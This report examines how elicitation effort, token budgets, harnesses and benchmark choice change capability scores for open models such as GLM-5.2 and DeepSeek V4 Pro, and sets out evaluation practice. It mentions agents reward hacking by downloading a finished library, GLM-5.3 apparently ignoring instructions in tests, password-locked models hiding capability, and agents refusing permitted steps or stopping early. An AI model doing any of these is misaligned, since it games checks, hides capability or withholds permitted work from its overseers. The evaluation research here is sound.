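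In cyber security, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on both CAISI's mostly public benchmarks and AISI's own tasks. If GLM-5.2 had relied heavily on memorised public tasks, it should have done worse relative to Opus 4.6 on AISI's tasks.

The choice of benchmarks has a larger measured effect. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI's wider set put it 8 months behind. The 6-month difference reflects both the selection of tests and how CAISI ran them, and it is larger than the whole 298-point CyberGym gain converted to months at the average rate.

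Even an honest selection of benchmarks goes out of date. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue against using one fixed set of benchmarks for all models because each benchmark belongs to a particular era. On CAISI's three mathematics benchmarks, V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored at least 96%. Such tests can hardly show which model is ahead now, and including many of them in an average makes the gap look small. Benchmarks can also be faulty. Epoch AI reviewed a batch of them in October and, according to Mantell and Stewart, rated one as verified and three as flawed, with too little information to judge another four.

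Reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the grader without doing the intended work, also raises scores. For example, an agent asked to write a software library from scratch can pass every test by downloading the finished library. In its test of this task, Z.ai used fixed rules and an AI judge to block actions such as downloading packages without permission. AsiaOne reports that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in Irregular's tests, so a written rule against shortcuts may not be enough.

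None of these causes easily explains why GLM-5.2's CyberGym score doubled. The model had the same weights, and therefore the same memorised material, at both budgets. But a longer run gives it more time to use a remembered fix or find a shortcut, so some of the added successes may not carry over to unfamiliar software.

### Whether CAISI's suite was slanted against V4 Pro

CAISI, a US government body, reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro is 8 months behind. Critics could accuse CAISI of picking tests on which the model does badly, and its report contains some evidence for this. One chart shows V4 Pro roughly level with US models on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report, while the chart beside it shows V4 Pro behind on CAISI's own selection. CAISI built two of the benchmarks with the widest gaps, CTF-Archive and PortBench, and outsiders can't inspect PortBench.

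CAISI responds that it committed to its suite in advance and did not choose benchmarks based on results. This addresses the most serious version of the charge if readers trust the statement, which a dated public list would let them check. But a suite chosen in advance can still be unbalanced, and the commitment doesn't cover the choice of harness or budget.

CAISI weighted the five domains equally, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract-reasoning benchmark in V4 Pro's results, so that one test made up a fifth of the assessment. V4 Pro scored 46% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 79%.

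CAISI's July results for GLM-5.2 don't include ARC-AGI-2, which was part of its V4 Pro evaluation. GLM-5.2 scored within about 2 points of V4 Pro on seven of the eight benchmarks used for both models, and 7 points higher on the eighth, CTF-Archive. Despite these small differences, CAISI matched V4 Pro to GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.2, which came out four months after GPT-5. GLM-5.2 may really be better, but the change in benchmarks probably explains part of the four-month difference, which suggests that the choice of benchmarks can change a model's estimated lag by a month or more.

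Other evidence makes deliberate slanting an unlikely explanation for the overall result. DeepSeek's own technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), says that V4 Pro and two other Chinese open models still lag behind closed ones on coding tasks for agents. ARC Prize, not CAISI, built ARC-AGI-2. UK AISI found that V4 Pro was 5 months behind on short cyber tasks and further behind on its cyber range. CAISI also published results that favour DeepSeek, such as V4 Pro's lower cost than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. The lag is real, but the 8-month estimate depends on the benchmark suite more than the narrow margin of 28 points implies.

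### Why the gains don't add up

Adding 298 points for tokens, and more for a better harness and fine-tuning, would probably overestimate a model's full headroom, because different kinds of effort often fix the same failures. In an invented example, an agent fails 40 of 100 tasks. A larger token budget would fix 20 of those failures and a better harness would fix 15, but 10 are in both groups, so using both would fix 25 rather than 35.

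Z.ai's score for GLM-5.2 on CyberGym is 77.2%. Tencent's *Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym* (2026) reports 84.8% for the same model running inside a system of specialised agents built to analyse vulnerabilities. Z.ai raised the score to 84.5% through further training, which *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes as fine-tuning of GLM-5.2. Each gain is equivalent to about 85 points on CAISI's scale. If the gains were independent, combining them would raise the score to about 90%.

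Tencent's earlier result suggests that much of the gain from its harness overlaps with the gain from the newer model. Its system scored 84.0% on CyberGym with GLM-5.1, 0.8 points less than with GLM-5.2, a difference that could be due to chance even with 1,507 tasks. In Z.ai's own tests, however, GLM-5.2 beat GLM-5.1 by more than 17 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The benchmarks differ, and CyberGym may contain tasks that no setup can solve. But a plausible explanation for the smaller gap is that Tencent's harness already supplies much of the planning and checking that Z.ai trained into GLM-5.2.

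Gains can also reinforce each other, so adding them up can underestimate their combined effect as well as overestimate it. A large token budget is of little use without compaction once the history outgrows the context window, and a model trained on long tasks can make better use of extra tokens.

Scores also have less room to rise when the tester has already put more effort into elicitation. AISI limits its short tasks to 2.5 million tokens, near the lower of SaferAI's budgets, so scores on them may still have most of the 298 points to gain. CAISI's limit on CTF-Archive, about 41 million raw tokens for the example agent described earlier, is close to SaferAI's higher budget.

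If the CyberGym gains carry over, GLM-5.2's CTF-Archive score could rise by roughly 9 to 30 percentage points without retraining, from CAISI's 39% to between 48% and 69%. Each doubling of the budget would add about 64 points on CAISI's scale. The low estimate assumes one doubling and no benefit from a better harness. The high estimate assumes two doublings plus the full 87 points from a specialised harness, with no overlap between the gains. The high estimate nearly matches GPT-5.5's published 70.5%, but GPT-5.5 was tested without the same extra budget and specialised harness.

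A developer can raise scores further with its own resources. In DeepSeek's own harness, the August version of V4 Pro scored 83.3% on CyberGym, compared with 52.7% for the original. DataNorth reported at the time that DeepSeek had not published the new weights, so users of the original could not download the improved version.

The table below converts the main gains to points. These gains come from different models and benchmarks, so they cannot be added to get a total for any one model.

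| Type of effort | Evidence | Gain in score | Gain in points | Do closed models gain too? | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the model's reasoning between turns | MiniMax M2 on Tau^2 | 64% to 87% | 230 | Usually handled by the developer's service | CAISI already does this, so its scores have nothing to gain |
| Larger token budget, cyber | GLM-5.2 on CyberGym, 2M to 50M tokens | 36.6% to 76.2% | 298 | Yes, GPT-5.5 gained 310 | 101 tasks; margin of ±106 points |
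| Larger token budget, software repair | Closed models on SWE-Bench Pro, 16M to 30M tokens | 0.3 percentage points | Close to 0 | Yes, by this amount | No open models tested |
| Richer general harness | DeepSeek V4 Pro on ProgramBench | 45.1% to 52.7% | 53 | Probably | Gain was under 1 percentage point on software repair |
| Specialised harness | GLM-5.2 in Tencent's system, CyberGym | 77.2% to 84.8% | 87 | Unmeasured in this system | Different testers, perhaps different budgets |
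| Fine-tuning by a small team | DeepSWE-Preview on SWE-bench Verified | 23% to 42% | 154 | Only if the developer offers it | A 32-billion-parameter model with a low starting score |
| Further training by the developer | GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench | 24.4% to 54.4% | 227 | Yes, in each new release | Z.ai may have scored the two models differently |
| Further training by the developer | GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 on CyberGym | 77.2% to 84.5% | 83 | Yes, in each new release | Little room left to improve |

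## How testers can check for capability they missed

A tester can look for gains like these before publishing a score. Published guidance covers most of the steps. To see how they fit together, suppose a tester has 96 private cyber tasks and wants to know what GLM-5.2 can do on them.

### Whom the guidance binds

Very little of the guidance is compulsory. CAISI describes its draft, NIST AI 800-2, as preliminary and its adoption as voluntary. The draft covers agents and plain language models, and CAISI took comments on it until 31 March 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote its guidance for third-party evaluators. The network left agent evaluations out of scope but noted that many of the practices also suit them. METR offers its 2024 guidelines as an example, and the AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*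 summarises a checklist the institute wrote for its own teams.

The closest thing to a legal duty is in the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Signatories to its safety and security chapter, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation. The Future of Life Institute lists fine-tuning, better harnesses and larger compute budgets among the measures this can involve.

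Signing is voluntary, and the European Commission says the chapter concerns only the providers of the most advanced models. Those providers have binding obligations under the EU's AI Act, and following the code is one way to show compliance. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) says they can also use other methods, and that the Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026. In a statement on the same site, the chapter's drafters wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to these obligations.

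These rules apply to companies that provide models, so an outside tester can publish a score after minimal elicitation without breaking them.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) turns the code into commitments for an imaginary developer. It is not binding either, but it is more specific than the other documents about when to stop.

### Naming the actor and the resources

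The tester first chooses whose use of the model the score should predict. The AI Security Institute says malicious actors differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and their access to computing power. A useful description of that user covers all three, for example "one competent engineer with no special knowledge of GLM, a month of evenings and $20,000 for computing".

The tester should write down the planned experiments before running the model. The International Network recommends agreeing on them in advance, which is called preregistration. Without it, a tester can stop tuning as soon as the score looks about right, which usually means it matches what the tester already believed.

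In its example framework, METR suggests asking the developer whether someone with general experience of language models, but no knowledge of the model being tested, would get close to the developer's best results with a simple harness. If not, the tester needs to find out what the developer does differently. Z.ai has no duty to tell an outside tester, though its model cards give part of the answer.

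### Reproducing an agent score

Next, the tester checks that the model is working properly. The International Network advises comparing early results with the developer's scores, because serving faults are hard to see in an average. It suggests using the exploratory set, which has only two to five items, enough to catch a broken chat template but far too few to catch a fault that lowers the score by ten points. A question-and-answer benchmark such as GPQA can be larger, but it doesn't test tool use.

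Testers can get a better check by running a public agent benchmark and comparing their score with the developer's. Z.ai reports 81.0% for GLM-5.2 on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, using Terminus-2, a harness that anyone can run. With one attempt per task, chance could move the tester's score by about 8 points in either direction. Five attempts per task would reduce that to about 4 points.

If the score is still too low, the tester can run the same harness on Z.ai's own service. A higher score there suggests that the tester's server is lowering the score or that the service adds aids that raise it. If both scores are low, the likely causes are the harness, the budget or an inflated score from the developer. This comparison is suitable only for public tasks, because it sends the tasks to the developer.

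METR also suggests testing the elicitation procedure itself on a "password-locked" model, one trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. Suppose such a model scores 60% with the password and 25% without it. If a team that doesn't know the password can raise the score to 55%, its methods have recovered 30 of the 35 hidden points. This is one of the few checks where the model's full capability is known. It is probably easier than the real problem, though, because a deliberately hidden skill is already fully formed and only has to be elicited.

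### Tuning on some tasks and scoring on others

The tester can now adjust the prompts and harness, but not by using the tasks that will produce the published score. The International Network calls adjusting them on those tasks one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

Suppose a tester tries ten versions of a harness on 70 tasks, and every version has a 50% chance of solving each task. The best of the ten will score about 59% through luck alone, then fall back to about 50% on new tasks.

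The International Network recommends three separate sets: two to five tasks for exploring, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. With 96 tasks, that could mean 3, 70 and 23. But if a score near 50% on 23 tasks is used to estimate performance on similar tasks, its margin of error is about 20 points. Repeating each task ten times doesn't help much, because the main uncertainty comes from which tasks ended up in the set.

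The International Network says its percentages are only a starting point and that the absolute size of the sets matters more. For this tester, a split of 3, 40 and 53 tasks would be better, because it cuts the margin of error to about 13 points and still leaves enough tasks to expose common faults. A tester with a similar public benchmark could tune on the public tasks and keep nearly all the private ones for scoring.

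METR describes the tuning as a loop in which the tester finds the most important causes of failure on the development tasks, fixes them and runs the tasks again. The tester can stop after dealing with every major type of failure, or after addressing the top five if new types keep appearing. The International Network and the AI Security Institute both want a record of changes that didn't work, which also saves the next team from repeating them.

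### Raising the budget until the curve flattens

Under METR's example framework, testers run agents until performance starts to level off or the cost matches what a skilled human would charge for the same task. With cheap open models, the cost condition is rarely met. An expert would need 20 hours for "The Last Ones", which would cost $2,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. At the prices AISI used, that would buy about 4.3 billion tokens from GLM-5.2, which is 43 times AISI's limit for one run, or 168 billion from DeepSeek V4 Pro. Testers will therefore have to look for the point where performance starts to level off.

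Testers can plot success rate against token budget from one set of long runs. If the harness records how many tokens each attempt had used when it succeeded, they can run every development task with a budget of 50 million tokens and read off the success rate at 25 million, 10 million and so on. This assumes that the agent doesn't pace itself according to a budget it has been told about.

If the last doubling of the limit still added several points to the score, the tester should raise the limit further or report the score as a lower bound. If the score appears to level off, the tester still has to rule out a turn cap or poor context compaction as the cause.

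### Reading the transcripts

Reading transcripts can help testers find out why a score is low. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on Cybench's 40 capture-the-flag tasks, with ten runs of each, that produced unexpectedly poor results. When the researchers read some of the low-scoring transcripts, they found agents that had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. They then searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", but the search missed many refusals because the models phrased them in different ways.

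Reading all 530 final transcripts from ten attempts at each of 53 tasks would take more than three working weeks at 15 minutes per transcript, so testers have to choose which to read. Dubois and colleagues suggest starting with runs that hit a limit or a tool error, tasks where repeated attempts gave different results, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easier ones. Suspiciously quick successes are also worth reading, since the agent may have found a shortcut. A language model can scan the remaining transcripts, provided someone checks a sample of its judgements.

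The table applies METR's categories to the failures that matter most for agents:

| What the transcript shows | Likely cause | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|
| The harness rejects a sensible command, or a tool crashes | Tool fault | Fix it and rerun |
| The agent hands in partial work or waits for approval with tokens left | Early stopping | Change the instructions or stopping rule and rerun |
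| The agent declines a step it appears able to do | Refusal | Record it separately and rerun if the aim is to measure ability |
| The tools work, but the agent repeatedly misunderstands the problem | Lack of skill | Try to improve it on development tasks, but leave it as a failure in the final score |

METR counts the first three kinds as spurious and lets testers fix them even on the final tasks. It also lets testers count such a run as a success without rerunning it, which seems too generous for long tasks, where an agent that gets past one fault may fail at the next step.

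Transcripts should also include how the agent's answer was graded. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends logging the grader's input, instructions and decision. A tester could then see whether the model gave a wrong answer or the grader misread a correct one. Misreading by the grader was the likely problem with GLM-5.2's mathematics scores.

Reading transcripts selectively can itself bias the comparison between models. A tester who reads only the open model's failures will fix only the open model's faults, and the gap with closed models will shrink for that reason alone. Testers would prevent this by reading the same number of transcripts from each model, chosen by the same rule.

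### Reporting limits and a margin

AISI asks testers to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, so that readers can tell whether a model did poorly because it is weak or because the limits were too tight. Testers should also publish the harness, the number of attempts and the serving setup.

METR also asks testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and that their safety margin is large enough to cover future elicitation. These declarations are more useful with numbers. Suppose GLM-5.2 scores 52% after tuning and is still gaining 3 points with each doubling of the token budget. The tester could predict about 58% for a similarly skilled group with four times the tokens, then add the 13-point sampling error to get an upper figure of about 71%. If a group with those resources later reaches 80%, the margin was too small, and the tester should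 use a larger one next time.

The prediction doesn't cover a much better harness or a fine-tune. The AI Security Institute said in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) that it had a long way to go before it could claim to be near the ceiling that a well-motivated actor might reach. Its methods have improved since then, but so have other people's.

### Inviting outsiders to beat the score

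METR proposes checking the declarations by having another team try to improve the result. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) gives a precedent. The published success rate on the InterCode CTF benchmark was up to 40% with GPT-4o, and another team raised it to 92% with five weeks of elicitation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also mentions reports of third parties using better harnesses to reveal cyber abilities that pre-deployment tests had missed.

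Petrov and Volkov work at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the offensive capabilities of AI. In March 2025 they opened two hacking competitions to AI teams, with $7,500 in prize money, and entered agents of their own:

| Competition | Best outside agent | Palisade's agents |
|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans, 20 challenges | 19 | 19 and 14 |
| Cyber Apocalypse, 62 challenges | 20 | 5, 3 and 2 |

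In the first competition, the outsiders solved no more challenges than Palisade's best agent, off-the-shelf Claude Code with a suitable prompt, but they did beat Palisade's purpose-built agent. Because Palisade had used the purpose-built agent to set the difficulty, its forecast that AI would solve about half the challenges was well below what the better agents achieved.

The outsiders' lead in the second competition was due more to a tool missing from Palisade's harness than to the crowd's skill. About two-thirds of the challenges required agents to connect to external machines, which the harness wasn't designed to do. The result is still useful, because the purpose of a second team is to find such gaps.

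The contest also showed that turnout can be a problem. Palisade invited nine start-ups that build offensive AI and none accepted, although another joined uninvited. Only one outside team entered the second competition. The rankings also compare whole agents, so they don't separate the harness's effect from the model's.

A contest for open models could fix that by giving every team the same weights. Teams could fine-tune them as well as build harnesses. However, the organiser would have to give up some private tasks and would be paying people to improve a cyber agent. It would also need rules about who may enter and what they may publish.

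### What the extra work costs

AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, so ten attempts at each of the 96 tasks would cost about $9,600 per model (96 × 10 × $10) before staff time. If every run cost as much as AISI's most expensive one, the total would still be below $57,600.

Petrov and Volkov give two figures for the work of building a harness. One team spent 17 hours adapting existing programs, while another spent about 500 hours on a custom design. Both solved 19 of the 20 challenges in the first competition, although that test was too easy to show what the extra hours were worth. The estimate below assumes a 40-hour week of tuning at $100 an hour:

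| Work for one model | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard score | 96 tasks × 10 attempts × $10 | $9,600 |
| Staff time for tuning | 40 hours × $100 | $4,000 |
| Ten harness versions on the tuning tasks | 10 × 40 tasks × $10 | $4,000 |
| Best-effort score on the final tasks | 53 tasks × 10 attempts × $10 | $5,300 |

The best-effort score adds $13,300 to the cost of an evaluation, somewhat more than the standard score costs. It would add $11,000 with 17 hours of staff time and $59,300 with 500 hours. Testers can use a custom harness for many models, so the lower figures better reflect the cost of adapting it to each one. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, 960 full-length attempts would cost about $570 at the developer's prices, and staff time would make up nearly all of the total.

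Time is probably a bigger obstacle than money. In 2024, the AI Security Institute described three levels of testing, from automated checks that take one or two weeks, including the report, to expert work that takes several weeks. A surprising result at one level leads to testing at the next. METR's example framework also permits lighter elicitation for models substantially behind the frontier.

Both rules save effort, but a model may look far behind, or unsurprising, because the first test elicited it poorly. The tester should therefore reproduce an agent score and read some transcripts before deciding that a model needs no further work.

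### Comparability and the two-score proposal

The main objection to tuning elicitation for each model is that it makes scores harder to compare and overfitting more likely. In 2024, the AI Security Institute listed the trade-off between tailoring elicitation to each model and keeping results comparable as a key question, and that question has no complete answer.

Separate development tasks prevent most of the overfitting but don't make scores comparable across models. To address this, a tester can publish two scores. The standard score uses one harness and one budget for every model. The best-effort score uses whatever works best for each model within a fixed allowance of staff hours, harness versions and computing. Kapoor and colleagues similarly recommend that open-world evaluations report best-case results alongside measures that account for effort, such as success per dollar.

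Equal allowances are not perfectly fair, because engineers who have worked with Claude for years will get more from 40 hours with Claude than from 40 hours with GLM. Including fine-tuning favours open models, but leaving it out ignores something their users can do. It is probably best to exclude fine-tuning from the comparison and report it separately.

People may also compare an open model's best-effort score with a closed model's standard score, which would repeat the mistake that put GLM-5.2 almost three months ahead of GPT-5.5 on CyberGym. This matters more as scores reach people who won't read the methods. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) notes that evaluation results increasingly inform regulatory compliance and insurance.

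Even so, with both a standard and a tuned score, readers don't have to guess how much the standard setup lowered each model's score. They can see whether tuning helped the open model more than the closed one, which is the evidence needed to establish a relative underestimate. Tuning only the strongest open model and the closed model nearest to it would be enough, at an extra cost of about $27,000 in the example. But with 53 tasks, a tester could detect only a large difference between the two gains. Detecting a shift of a few points would require a much bigger set.

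### When to test again

In 2024, the AI Security Institute suggested retesting a system after significant changes to it, such as fine-tuning, new tools or a longer context window, and after outside developments such as a new agent framework. The developer of a closed model controls many of these changes and can tell the tester about them. With an open model, the tester has to watch for new harnesses and public fine-tunes, and won't hear about private ones.

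Testers rarely need to repeat the full evaluation. They can first try the new harness or fine-tuned model on the development tasks, where one pass over 40 tasks costs $400. If the gain is within the published margin, the old report still holds. If the gain exceeds the margin, they can rerun the final tasks for $5,300, and also rerun the closed model if the new harness works with both models.

Each repeat makes the final tasks a little less useful. Once a tester has used them to choose between harnesses, they have become tuning tasks, and the next comparison needs new ones. It helps to hold some tasks back from the start. Retesting stops being worthwhile when a stronger open model appears. After GLM-5.3's weights were released, a tester with money for one more evaluation would have learned more from testing that model than from retesting GLM-5.2.
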